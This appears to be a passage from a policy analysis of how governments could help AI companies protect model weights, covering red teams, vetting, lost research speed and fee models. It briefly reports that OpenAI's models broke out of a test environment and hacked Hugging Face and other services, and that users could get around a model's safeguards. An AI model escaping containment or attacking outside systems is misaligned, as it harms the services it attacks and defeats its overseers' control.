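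The checks also have to be enforced. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that auditors found TSA had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months after notices that should have disqualified them. An AI company has stronger reasons than an airport to act on a warning about an employee, but if a careless agency clears someone, the company could be less watchful than it would have been on its own.

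### What government red teams can add

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Google and Microsoft have their own, and Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outside teams as well. Mitch and colleagues think teams from the NSA, the armed forces and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, could add things that a company can't buy.

Government teams have classified knowledge of how particular states operate. Defense Department teams take part in a program that uses secret intelligence reports to imitate real attackers more closely. Government teams also have practice on the isolated networks that hold classified information. Few private testers ever see these networks, which SL5 networks would closely resemble.

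Another is patience. Commercial tests usually last two to three months, judging by several providers' websites. A CISA team once spent about eight months attacking a federal civilian agency as a hostile state would, trying to get in, stay hidden and find routes to other systems. A company could pay a private firm for eight months of work, so the difference in length is partly a matter of money.

That exercise also shows the limits of the argument about secret knowledge. By CISA's account, the team first got in through a server that the agency hadn't patched against a publicly known flaw. Even an attacker with rare skills will use an easy way in if there is one, and a company that hasn't closed the easy ones won't learn much from the rest of a classified exercise.

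The government also has few of these teams. Mitch and colleagues describe long-standing trouble hiring and keeping staff, and heavy demand from across the Defense Department. Cuts in early 2025 shrank CISA's red team. One tester said publicly that a canceled contract had ended the work of a 100-person group. CISA replied that its red team was still operating and that it had ended only contracts it considered duplicates.

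CISA was still rebuilding in the fall of 2026. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said operational teams and regional staff came first, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Roughly 250 recruits were waiting for clearances, so the shortage of cleared people is holding up CISA's work. An AI company that asked for an eight-month exercise would compete with federal agencies, power grids and weapons programs for the same testers.

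Companies may not want the help because they worry about showing their secrets to a government, about disruption, and about whether regulators would use what the testers found. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the testers work openly beside the company's own defenders. The company would learn less about whether it can spot an intruder, but the first visit would be easier to accept.

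### The competition for people

Companies can and do hire people who used to work for intelligence agencies. Paul Nakasone, the general who led the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Rob Joyce, who once ran the NSA's main hacking unit, contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Companies can also hire this kind of experience by the month from Irregular and similar firms.

People who leave an agency keep their skills and judgment, including a sense of how attackers choose targets and what frustrates them. They can't lawfully share secrets, and they no longer see new intelligence, so their knowledge of current operations goes out of date. Their clearances also lapse, though a new sponsor can usually reinstate one within about two years of their departure. Hiring them gives a company most of the general expertise the claim refers to, but little current intelligence.

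AI is making some of the expertise less scarce. According to Gekker and colleagues, AI systems have only recently gained the ability to find and exploit software flaws without human help. Frontier companies can use their own best models before anyone else, as Anthropic can with Mythos, and a model can search a company's code for weaknesses all day at far lower cost than a specialist. This weakens the idea that a company must borrow a state's hackers to find its vulnerabilities.

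However, foreign intelligence services get similar tools, sometimes only months later, and defenders have to fix every flaw that matters because an attacker needs only one. Analyzing code alone also won't reveal that a cleaner at a chip factory reports to a foreign agency. AI models can do part of a red team's work well, but they are a poor substitute for counterintelligence.

The worst shortage of money may be on the government's side. Federal law caps most civil servants' salaries just under $200,000 a year. Some agencies can pay cybersecurity staff more, but none can offer shares. The current and former OpenAI employees who sold stock in October 2025 made an average of $11 million each. A government tester with the right skills has a strong reason to leave. A subsidy that helped AI companies hire more security staff would strengthen it, and taxpayers could end up funding the loss of staff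 from the agencies that protect them.

The government's own red teams would cost much less than the subsidies discussed so far. If each member costs $400,000 a year, including training, equipment and overhead, a team of 100 costs $40 million a year, compared with $855 million for the 90 percent match at a single company. If each eight-month campaign took 15 people, the team could run about ten a year, more than enough for the handful of companies at the frontier. Building the team would take time because recruits need clearances and experience, and Congress would have to let agencies pay enough to keep them.

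So the claim that cash can't help is right about some shortages and wrong about others.

| What companies are short of | Can they buy it? | What would supply more |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled security staff | Yes, often from government | Higher pay, training, AI tools |
| Isolated networks, secure rooms, protected chips | Yes, over several years | Spending and early orders |
| Methods nobody has developed yet | Partly | Research, public or private |
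| Checks against intelligence files | No | New legal powers and more vetting staff |
| Current intelligence on attackers | No | Tearlines, and clearances for a few security staff |
| Red teams with classified knowledge | No | Better-paid government testers |

A company moving from SL3 to SL4 is limited mostly by its own willingness to spend. Gekker and colleagues, who make the strongest case for government help, say that private investment can cover that move. A shortage of cleared people and state expertise is a better explanation at SL5, where vetting and counterintelligence depend on powers that no company has. Even at SL5, a company could build most of what the draft standard requires without help, and it would need to do so before the government's contribution was worth much. Secret warnings, for example, are of little use to a company if an intruder can copy the weights from its network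 in an afternoon.

Where cleared people and state expertise are the real shortage, that is an argument against giving companies cash, but not against other public support. The state would have to supply vetting, intelligence and red teams whoever paid for them. These cost little compared with buildings and chips, and the main obstacles are laws on who may be vetted and cleared, and pay scales too low to keep the agencies' best people.

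## Lost research speed: a cost that grants do not cover

Even a company that could buy everything SL5 requires, and clear everyone it wanted to, might hold back because tight security slows its work. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that delays to research and products are the main burden of security, larger than the expense of staff and equipment. A grant can pay for guards and chips, but it can't make up for the time a company loses to its rivals.

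### How security slows the work

In October 2024, Anthropic listed the controls it planned for its ASL-3 protections. An employee who needed access to model weights would have to give a reason, get approval and confirm the request with a physical security device. Access would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Staff would also need approval to install software on their own machines.

Each wait may be short, but the waits add up because researchers use the result of one experiment to choose the next. A researcher who runs two-day experiments one after another can finish 15 in a month. If each experiment must first wait a day for approval, the researcher can finish only ten.

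Restricting information to small groups also slows research, though less visibly. When only a few people may know about a training method, fewer people can spot its flaws, and one team may repeat an experiment that another team has already seen fail. Safety research can suffer as much as product work, since much of it consists of testing the newest model in many ways, and companies guard that model most closely.

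Employees also dislike the rules. Brundage notes that they get annoyed at having to use a company phone, let alone at leaving their electronics outside the office. Researchers who get annoyed enough could join a competitor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals that ignore this burden will lead to more inertia, and urges companies to survey their staff before redesigning how they work.

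How much a slowdown matters depends on how close the competition is. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and new security rules halve its speed. After six months it has done three months' work and lost its lead. A 10 percent slowdown would take 30 months to erase the same lead. Brundage uses the 50 percent figure as a hypothetical and thinks most single measures slow research far less. Introducing them all at once would be disruptive, so companies tighten security gradually.

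### What companies have reported

Few measurements of lost research speed exist, though Anthropic built its prototype isolated networks mainly to get some. The most detailed public account of a delay comes from OpenAI, after an accident in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and four other services.

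OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, as were many smaller jobs. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

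The one number OpenAI gave is for monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This is an added computing expense, not a 20 percent slowdown. A company that spends $100 million on running monitored models would spend about $20 million more on monitoring. If it can find the chips, it can pay for the extra computing power, and a grant could help. But no grant would have shortened the two weeks that engineers spent testing and rebuilding the research environment.

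This evidence is limited because OpenAI was containing its own models rather than keeping out spies, though the two tasks share some measures, such as isolating networks and removing standing access rights. An emergency rebuild probably takes longer than a planned one. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, quoted online commenters who suspected that a safety pause could become an excuse for a disappointing training run, and outsiders can't easily tell a real pause from an excuse. OpenAI's account shows that security can delay a company's biggest projects, but not how much a well-planned move to SL5 would slow them.

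The pause came at an awkward time commercially. Liu reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and that some investors were disappointed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon but acknowledged that the pause would affect later ones.

### Two companies and a head start

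Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by looking after itself whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they cooperated. The article was about slowing AI development in general, but the same reasoning applies to security.

This example compares two American companies with similar models. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars, and zero is the result when neither company hardens its systems.

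- Hardening costs a company 1 directly, for staff, buildings and equipment.
- It saves the company 3 in expected losses from theft.
- A company that hardens alone loses 8 in business to its rival, because its products arrive late.
- If both harden, neither gets a head start, and each loses only 1 from the delay.

A company that hardens alone gets 3 − 1 − 8 = −6. If both harden, each gets 3 − 1 − 1 = +1.

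| One company's result | Rival hardens | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It hardens | +1 | −6 |
| It holds back | +8 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 0 by holding back too and −6 by hardening its security. If the rival hardens, the company gets +8 by holding back and +1 by hardening. The company therefore holds back in either case, and the rival reasons the same way, so both get 0 when they could have had +1 by both hardening.

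Now suppose the government offers to pay the whole direct cost. A company that hardens then gets −5 if the other holds back and +2 if the other also hardens. Holding back would still get it 0 in the first case and +8 in the second, so neither company hardens or claims the grant.

A company that expects its rival not to harden would need a payment of more than 6 to harden, and one that expects its rival to harden would need more than 7. To get both to harden, the government would have to pay each more than 7. Taxpayers would spend over 14 on hardening that directly costs 2, and the owners would keep the entire payment plus the +1 they could have had without it.

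A rule requiring both companies to harden their security gets each of them to +1 without public money. The rule leaves the owners better off because it removes the head start that each company feared giving the other, whereas the mandate in the earlier single-company example left the owners worse off.

The rule works only if the government enforces it. A company that secretly ignored it would get 8 instead of 1, so the expected penalty for cheating must exceed 7. If inspectors would catch only half of all cheats, the penalty itself would have to exceed 14. Under a private agreement, companies would have the same incentive to cheat but no inspectors. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find out how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

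### Testing the example

OpenAI did slow down alone, though no company in the example would. One explanation is that the Hugging Face attack raised the losses OpenAI expected. With the other figures unchanged, a company would harden alone if doing so saved it more than 9. A company that has just had a serious incident may well fear losses on that scale, but a policy of waiting for an incident comes too late to protect the weights.

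The result also depends heavily on the loss of 8 for a company that hardens alone, which is more than OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A small delay wouldn't cost that much. If the loss were less than 2, the company would come out ahead without any help.

Better tools could bring the loss down to that range. Brundage's example is single sign-on, which made work safer and easier by letting staff log in once for many programs. The open code libraries that Brundage proposes, which would let staff use a model without being able to copy it, could do the same for work with model weights. If such tools cut the loss from hardening alone to 1.5 and the shared delay to 0.2, hardening alone yields +0.5 and hardening together yields +1.8, which is more than the 1.5 from holding back. Both companies would then harden without a grant or a rule, which is a good argument for publicly funding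 research on the tools.

Grants matter in the range just above that. If a company loses 2.5 by hardening alone and 0.3 from the delay when both harden, neither hardens if it must pay the direct cost of 1 itself. If a grant covers that cost, both harden. So a grant for equipment can work, but only where the delay is already small.

Foreign rivals weaken the case for the rule, because an American law doesn't bind a developer in China. If each hardened company lost a further 3 to that developer, following the rule would leave each at −2. Any further loss above 1 would leave the companies worse off than if neither had hardened. Brundage thought in 2025 that American companies were further ahead of China's DeepSeek than some commentators realized, chiefly because they had more computing power, but that this could change quickly. Hardening would also slow a foreign rival that had been relying on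 stolen weights.

The public might still want the rule, since the example leaves out harm to outsiders. If so, the government could bring the companies back to zero by paying them 2 each, compared with the 7 or more it takes to persuade them without a rule.

A company may also harden to win government customers who require it. In the example, the extra profit from those customers would have to exceed 6 to make hardening alone worthwhile. The Defense Department contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each, so even if every dollar were profit, one contract would improve the company's result only from −6 to −5.8. Much larger government contracts could change the decision, and so could demand for the same protection from banks or hospitals.

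### What companies promise if rivals hold back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Whatever rivals do, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to complete ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

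Anthropic's new policy puts stronger security on its list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts, or automate AI research, would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. But it writes that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

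Anthropic argues, much as in the example, that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is sound within its limits, but accepting it also frees Anthropic from a promise that could have become very expensive.

Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will match or exceed their protections before going ahead. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to copy it but not necessarily a delay. In a close race with one careless rival, as in the example, it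 says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. That minimum could be very low if the rival was careless. OpenAI was still using the framework in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and Europe.

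The Preparedness Framework also requires extra protection during development for models at its highest danger level, even if OpenAI never releases them, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details vague or missing. OpenAI went further in practice in August, when it put its strictest controls on Astra, a model that it suspected had reached that level in cyberattacks. By November it was proposing shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the essay described the company's pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

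Google DeepMind kept the most flexibility. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is the most useful of the three in a close race, but only if others make it too. If both companies in the example promised to harden whenever the other did, neither could gain the 8 by holding back, because the other would hold back as well. They would be choosing between 0 each and +1 each. But each company would need to know what the other had done. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply, and a company that describes its defenses in detail also helps anyone planning to break through them. Government inspectors could confirm that both had hardened without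 publishing how.

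## Which forms of public support withstand the objections

A rule that binds every developer could get them to harden together, but it can't supply what they lack, such as checks against intelligence files or chips that nobody has designed yet. Public support might. The objections so far suggest four questions to ask of any proposal:

- **Does it change what companies do?** If they would have bought the same security anyway, the money only makes the owners richer.
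- **Does it supply something they can't buy?** A company can hire guards, but it can't hire the NSA.
- **Who keeps the value?** A tool that every developer can use is easier to defend than a building that only one of them occupies.
- **Could the companies pay for it?** If they could, the state may still be the right supplier, but it has good reason to send a bill.

The table gives short answers for the main forms of support.

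| Form of support | Changes what companies do? | Supplies what they can't buy? | Who keeps the value? | Could companies pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum grant | No | No | Owners | Yes |
| Matching grant | Yes, where the delay is small | No | Owners and the public | Yes, except some small developers |
| Research with published results | Yes, if it makes secure work quicker | Partly | Anyone who uses the results | Jointly, but each would wait for the others |
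| Testers, warnings and vetting | Yes, if companies act on the findings | Yes | The company and the public | Yes, easily |
| Government-owned facilities | Only if companies move in | Partly | The public, if tenants pay rent | Yes, through rent |

### Cash grants

To run a grant program, an agency would take applications, agree with each company on a list of security work and pay part of the cost. Thiergart asked for public funding in 2025, but the more detailed proposals are mostly for other forms of support.

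A lump sum does badly on all four questions. A matching grant can change what a company buys, but it pays only for things the company could have bought itself and does little when the company's main worry is falling behind rivals.

A government could improve a grant by paying for results. For example, it could release the money only after skilled testers had tried and failed to copy the model's weights. The company would then gain nothing by relabeling ordinary costs as security. However, the testers' failure would show only that they didn't succeed in the time they had, and nobody yet knows how to certify an SL5 system.

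Small developers with dangerous models have the best claim to cash, and the most valuable companies have the weakest.

### Research with published results

Nevo's IFP essay proposes a two-to-three-year "national AI security sprint", in which the White House's National Security Council and science office would coordinate the agencies. Much of the work would be research. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund work on encrypted computing and tamper-resistant hardware, or carry it out with AI and chip companies. They would also look for ways to stop side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from a chip's timing, power use or other physical traces.

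Nevo wants this research to reach at least level 5 on the nine-level scale that US agencies use to rate a technology's maturity. At that level, a prototype works in realistic conditions. Many ideas stall around this point because they are too practical for universities and too risky for manufacturers.

For software, DARPA would extend an existing program for rewriting old code in safer forms. It would also support formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. It would try to make this method usable by companies that have no experts in it.

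The SL5 Task Force has begun work of this kind without waiting for the government. It brings together more than 50 people, including AI company decision-makers, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that runs it. Its working groups cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff. They plan to prototype protections that work across a whole cluster of chips, and they also want research partnerships with the government.

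Research does well on the first question when it reduces the time a company loses to security. A grant to help pay for today's cumbersome tools doesn't do that. But companies don't have to use the results of the research, and designs for better-protected chips help nobody until a manufacturer builds them.

Some of the missing security technology isn't for sale. Nevo notes that the US government has declined to share some of its anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Licensing or releasing that technology to chip designers would cost taxpayers little compared with reinventing it. But a foreign intelligence service could obtain the designs and learn to defeat the technology in American weapons too, so officials would have to decide case by case what to share.

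Who keeps the value of publicly funded security work depends on the terms of the funding. Nevo suggests, among other channels, the federal small-business research program, whose winners normally keep the rights to what they invent. To make the resulting tool available to everyone, the agency would have to require publication or low-cost licensing as a condition of the award. Publication would also help Chinese developers protect their own models, but it wouldn't make American models easier to steal if the protection is sound, just as good encryption stays secure when its design is public.

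The companies could afford this research, but each has reason to let the others pay. Suppose a program costs $200 million and the results are worth $60 million to each of five developers and $1 billion to everyone else. No single company would spend $200 million to gain $60 million. If all five paid $40 million, each would net $20 million, but a company that refused to pay while the others funded the program would gain the full $60 million. A compulsory levy on the companies would solve this problem without taxpayer money.

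If the results were worth only $30 million to each of the five developers, together they would willingly pay at most $150 million, which is less than the program costs. Taxpayers could put in the last $50 million for a benefit of $1 billion. None of the subsidy would be a windfall, because the research would not otherwise happen. However, the government doesn't know the true figures, and the companies would have reason to understate what the results were worth to them.

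Companies will sometimes contribute without a levy. OpenAI, for example, pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute. With support from Microsoft and others, the fund has more than £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, but the same arrangement could fund work on preventing theft. OpenAI's pledge is small, though, at roughly 0.02 percent of what the company spent in 2025.

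### Testers, warnings and vetting

Only the state can supply some services. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter in "live-fire" exercises. They would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's login to see what a disloyal insider could do. Nevo also proposes a dedicated effort to collect intelligence on threats to AI companies and share it with them. CISA would work with DCSA, the federal vetting agency, on ways to screen employees.

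Quarterly tests are ambitious but possible. Five developers would need 20 exercises a year. If each exercise took 15 testers three months, the program would need 75 full-time testers. At the $400,000 per tester assumed earlier, they would cost about $30 million a year. Finding them would be harder, since federal agencies already struggle to staff their own teams. The CIA's part would also need care, because a 1947 law bars it from any internal security role in the United States.

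Rosen and Covino propose a lighter form of support in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. They want the NSA's AI Security Center to extend the agency's industry partnership program to AI developers and the data centers that hold their models' weights. Companies that chose to join would get help detecting and analyzing threats. This would be easier to start because the NSA already runs the program.

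The least intrusive approach that Mitch and colleagues compared lets companies regulate themselves, with the government helping where it can. Besides red teams and vetting, the government would provide a single federal contact for intelligence and technical standards for protecting weights, written by NIST, the federal standards agency. They rate this approach "low" both for the security it would achieve and for the likelihood that companies would go along with it, and give it their best rating only for how little it would burden companies.

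Those ratings show why the first question matters even for services that nobody else can supply. After a test reveals weaknesses, a company may decide that fixing them would take too long. Nevo's plan would require companies to fix critical flaws quickly, which the voluntary model does not. The voluntary model also helps only the companies that sign up, so a thief can target one that didn't.

Companies can afford these services without a subsidy. The usual argument for free help is that it encourages companies to accept it. That supports not charging for each visit, but it doesn't require taxpayers to cover the whole cost.

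### Government-owned facilities

Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data center is unlikely to be built without government support, and proposes three stages. The defense and energy departments, together with CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, would first study whether existing government or commercial sites could be adapted. Small pilots would follow, with enough capacity to run finished models but not to train new ones. If the pilots worked, the government would build the full-scale SL5 centers.

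Nevo suggests that the pilots could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training that it was too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data center. Few companies would build a facility for an emergency that may never happen, but the public would benefit a good deal from having one if it did.

Rosen and Covino also want a small pilot, run with industry, to test the feasibility and cost of advanced security measures. The pilot would measure how much SL5 costs and how much it slows staff, two figures missing from this debate. An agency could publish both without revealing how the protections work.

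Full-scale centers are harder to justify. A company would move its models in only if the gain in security was worth the inconvenience, so the government could end up with expensive, unused buildings full of aging chips. Classified government work could fill some of the space, but whether companies used the rest would depend largely on the rent.

Suppose a secure data center costs $20 billion, and one with the same computing power and ordinary security would cost $16.7 billion. The companies would have paid for the ordinary center anyway. If they pay rent that covers $16.7 billion, taxpayers pay only the $3.3 billion for extra security and own the building at the end. If the companies use the center for free, taxpayers have given them $16.7 billion of ordinary computing power, and the program becomes the kind of data center subsidy that Warren and other critics objected to in 2025.

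Ownership also gives the government control over who enters and which models run there. Supporters may see that as a benefit, while a company might worry about depending on a landlord that is also its regulator and customer. The case for a pilot is strong, because it is cheap and the findings would help everyone. The decision on whether to spend tens of billions can wait until the pilot has produced results.

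### What governments do now

The main US and British programs do not pay AI companies to harden their systems. In June 2026, however, President Trump ordered agencies to offer in-kind help, which is a subsidy if the companies get it free or below cost.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the budget director 30 days to find out whether existing grant programs had money for "applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection," meaning AI that finds flaws in software. The wording doesn't exclude frontier companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI both build models that do this well. But the money would pay for developing the tool, not for protecting the weights of the model behind it.

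Most of the order's other help goes elsewhere. It directs CISA to make security tools easier to get for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. AI developers may show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but the order rules out any compulsory license. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury's 2027 budget didn't specifically request money for the software-flaw clearinghouse the order told it to help set up.

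The offer of help came three days later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Trump gave the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs, along with the director of the NSA, 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI, including from distillation. The deadline fell on October 3. The partnerships may include:

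- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone"
- better physical and digital security at data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

The list is an unusually good match for the services that companies can't buy, and the condition on research resembles this section's second question. The item on data centers is the vaguest, since it could mean anything from an inspection to publicly funded equipment. The memorandum sets no price for any of the help. Because companies may decline, the memorandum also has the weakness that Mitch and colleagues found in the voluntary model.

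In the same memorandum, Trump asked for a plan to give national security agencies more computing power, including AI facilities built to high security requirements, if Congress provides the money. These facilities would serve the government's own users, and the memorandum does not give private companies space in them. They resemble Nevo's SL5 centers and could produce much of the same engineering knowledge. Trump also told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, which could ease the shortage of government testers.

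The third American measure asks the companies to do more and offers no public money. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that companies training frontier models should set up four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. The controls mainly concern what the models can do and whether they break into other systems, so a company could meet them and still guard its weights poorly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."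 Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that the companies should police themselves.

Britain has come closer to shared research. *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), published by the government in January 2026, announced a joint program on protecting model weights and other sensitive material. The science department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre run it together. They listed eight possible research areas, including encrypted computing that outsiders can verify, controls that prevent copying of weights, and monitoring of the fast links between chips. They planned technical pilots in a controlled environment, but said the announcement was "not a procurement or funding competition." They also asked industry who would buy stronger protection and how much investment was appropriate, which they wouldn't need to ask if the market were already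 supplying enough.

Other British money has gone mostly to researchers. The AI Security Institute (2025) offered the research community grants of £50,000 to £200,000, which are small sums for a frontier company. LASR, a British laboratory for AI security research that brings together government, universities and industry, has invited projects on signing model weights cryptographically, so that users can detect any change to them. The National Cyber Security Centre offers a free Early Warning service to organizations in general, not just AI developers, and the UK government has asked businesses to join it as part of a voluntary pledge.

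### Charging for government expertise

The American partnerships don't settle who pays. The state could supply its testers and vetting staff and charge the companies for them, so that companies could use the state's expertise without a taxpayer subsidy.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked this way for decades. Congress gave it a budget of $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, and it expects to recover about $818.8 million of that from the companies it regulates, according to the agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Service fees, which cover work done for a particular company, such as an inspection or a license review, are $337 an hour for most work and should bring in $188.2 million. Annual fees, which licensees owe whether or not they have used the agency's time, should bring in the other $630.6 million.

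The service fees rest on a 1952 law that encourages federal agencies in general to recover the cost of services they provide to identifiable recipients. The annual fees depend on a separate law for the nuclear regulator, so an annual levy on AI developers would need a new act of Congress.

Taxpayers still cover part of the nuclear regulator's budget. Congress has excluded $152.6 million from the fees this year, including $14.4 million for homeland security work that isn't tied to one plant. Small businesses and nonprofit universities also get fee relief. The homeland security exclusion could be a model for dividing the cost of protecting AI. A company would pay to test its own network, and taxpayers would pay to find out what foreign intelligence services are planning, because that information helps many other people.

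The prices would be modest. An eight-month exercise with 15 testers would cost about $5 million, based on the nuclear regulator's hourly rate and its usual working year for inspection staff. Anthropic took in more than that in an average hour of the third quarter of 2026. If a full background investigation costs $6,000, vetting 5,000 employees would cost $30 million.

However, a fee for each service could deter the customers that matter most. In the earlier invented example, a theft would cost the company $10 billion and outsiders $90 billion. Suppose a $5 million exercise lowers the chance of theft by 0.02 percentage points. The expected saving is $2 million for the company and $18 million for everyone else, so the company would refuse to pay for the exercise even though its total benefit is $20 million.

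The annual fee avoids this problem. A company that has to pay its levy anyway owes nothing more for another test, so it only has to weigh the disruption. Suppose a program of testers, vetting staff and laboratories costs $100 million a year, and Congress divides the bill between the two kinds of fee as the nuclear regulator does. Hourly charges would raise $23 million, and the levy would raise $77 million, or $15.4 million from each of five developers. That is less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. A levy in proportion to each company's spending on AI research would be easier on smaller developers, and it could start at $1 billion a year in spending, the threshold Anthropic suggested for industry rules.

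Warnings should stay free, because a company that declined to pay might miss the one message that would have stopped a theft.

A common objection is that an agency grows dependent on those who pay it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fee rule offers some support for this worry. The rule caps what the agency can charge for many reviews, and *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty* (2026) presented the caps as a way to make costs more predictable for companies and lower barriers to nuclear projects. If a review costs more than the cap, someone else has to pay for the rest or the staff have to stop early.

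Still, the caps came from an executive order that Trump signed in May 2025, not from companies threatening to withhold their fees, and a tax-funded agency would have faced the same pressure. Congress also sets the nuclear regulator's budget, which determines the fees, so a plant owner can't cut an inspector's pay by complaining about an inspection.

AI would be a harder case because so few companies would pay. If one of five equal payers left the frontier, the agency would have to raise the levy on the other four by a quarter or shrink. Something similar has happened on a small scale at the nuclear regulator. Its hourly rate rose from $318 to $337, mainly because it lost about 121 full-time positions in direct program work, most of them through resignations. Congress could soften the effect by covering a fixed share of the AI program from taxes. Even then, government testers would be more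 independent than a private auditor that the company picks and can replace.

The companies' reluctance to let agencies into their networks is a more serious difficulty, because recent events have given them reasons for it. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, after a demonstration that users could get around the models' safeguards. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company cut off all users in response. Officials eased the controls two weeks later and lifted them on Fable on June 30. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the source of this account, supports the controls and recommends that the government learn of powerful models while companies are still using them only internally. A security chief who reads it might well hesitate to invite federal testers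 to look for weaknesses.

The NSA's interest in AI models could add to the unease. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" of them. The NSA helps companies keep intruders out, but it also breaks into computers abroad, so companies with customers in Europe and Asia have to consider how a partnership with it would look to those customers.

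The June memorandum adds a threat to the offer of help. Trump ordered national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. The trade publication Breaking Defense connected the clause to the administration's complaint that Anthropic had tried to limit how the government used its models, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* described it similarly. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to keep sharing threat intelligence. A company in a dispute with the government might therefore keep receiving warnings, but only while officials allowed it.

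A fee helps a little with this problem, because a company that pays for a test under contract has more bargaining power than one that accepts free help. It can negotiate who sees the findings, whether regulators may use them and when the testers must destroy their copies. These limits would offer little protection without the force of law, since the agencies on the other side of the contract answer to the same president who can order a ban.

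The government also has to protect companies' secrets. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would create another target for attackers. Government testers could reduce that risk by working on the company's machines and leaving their notes there.
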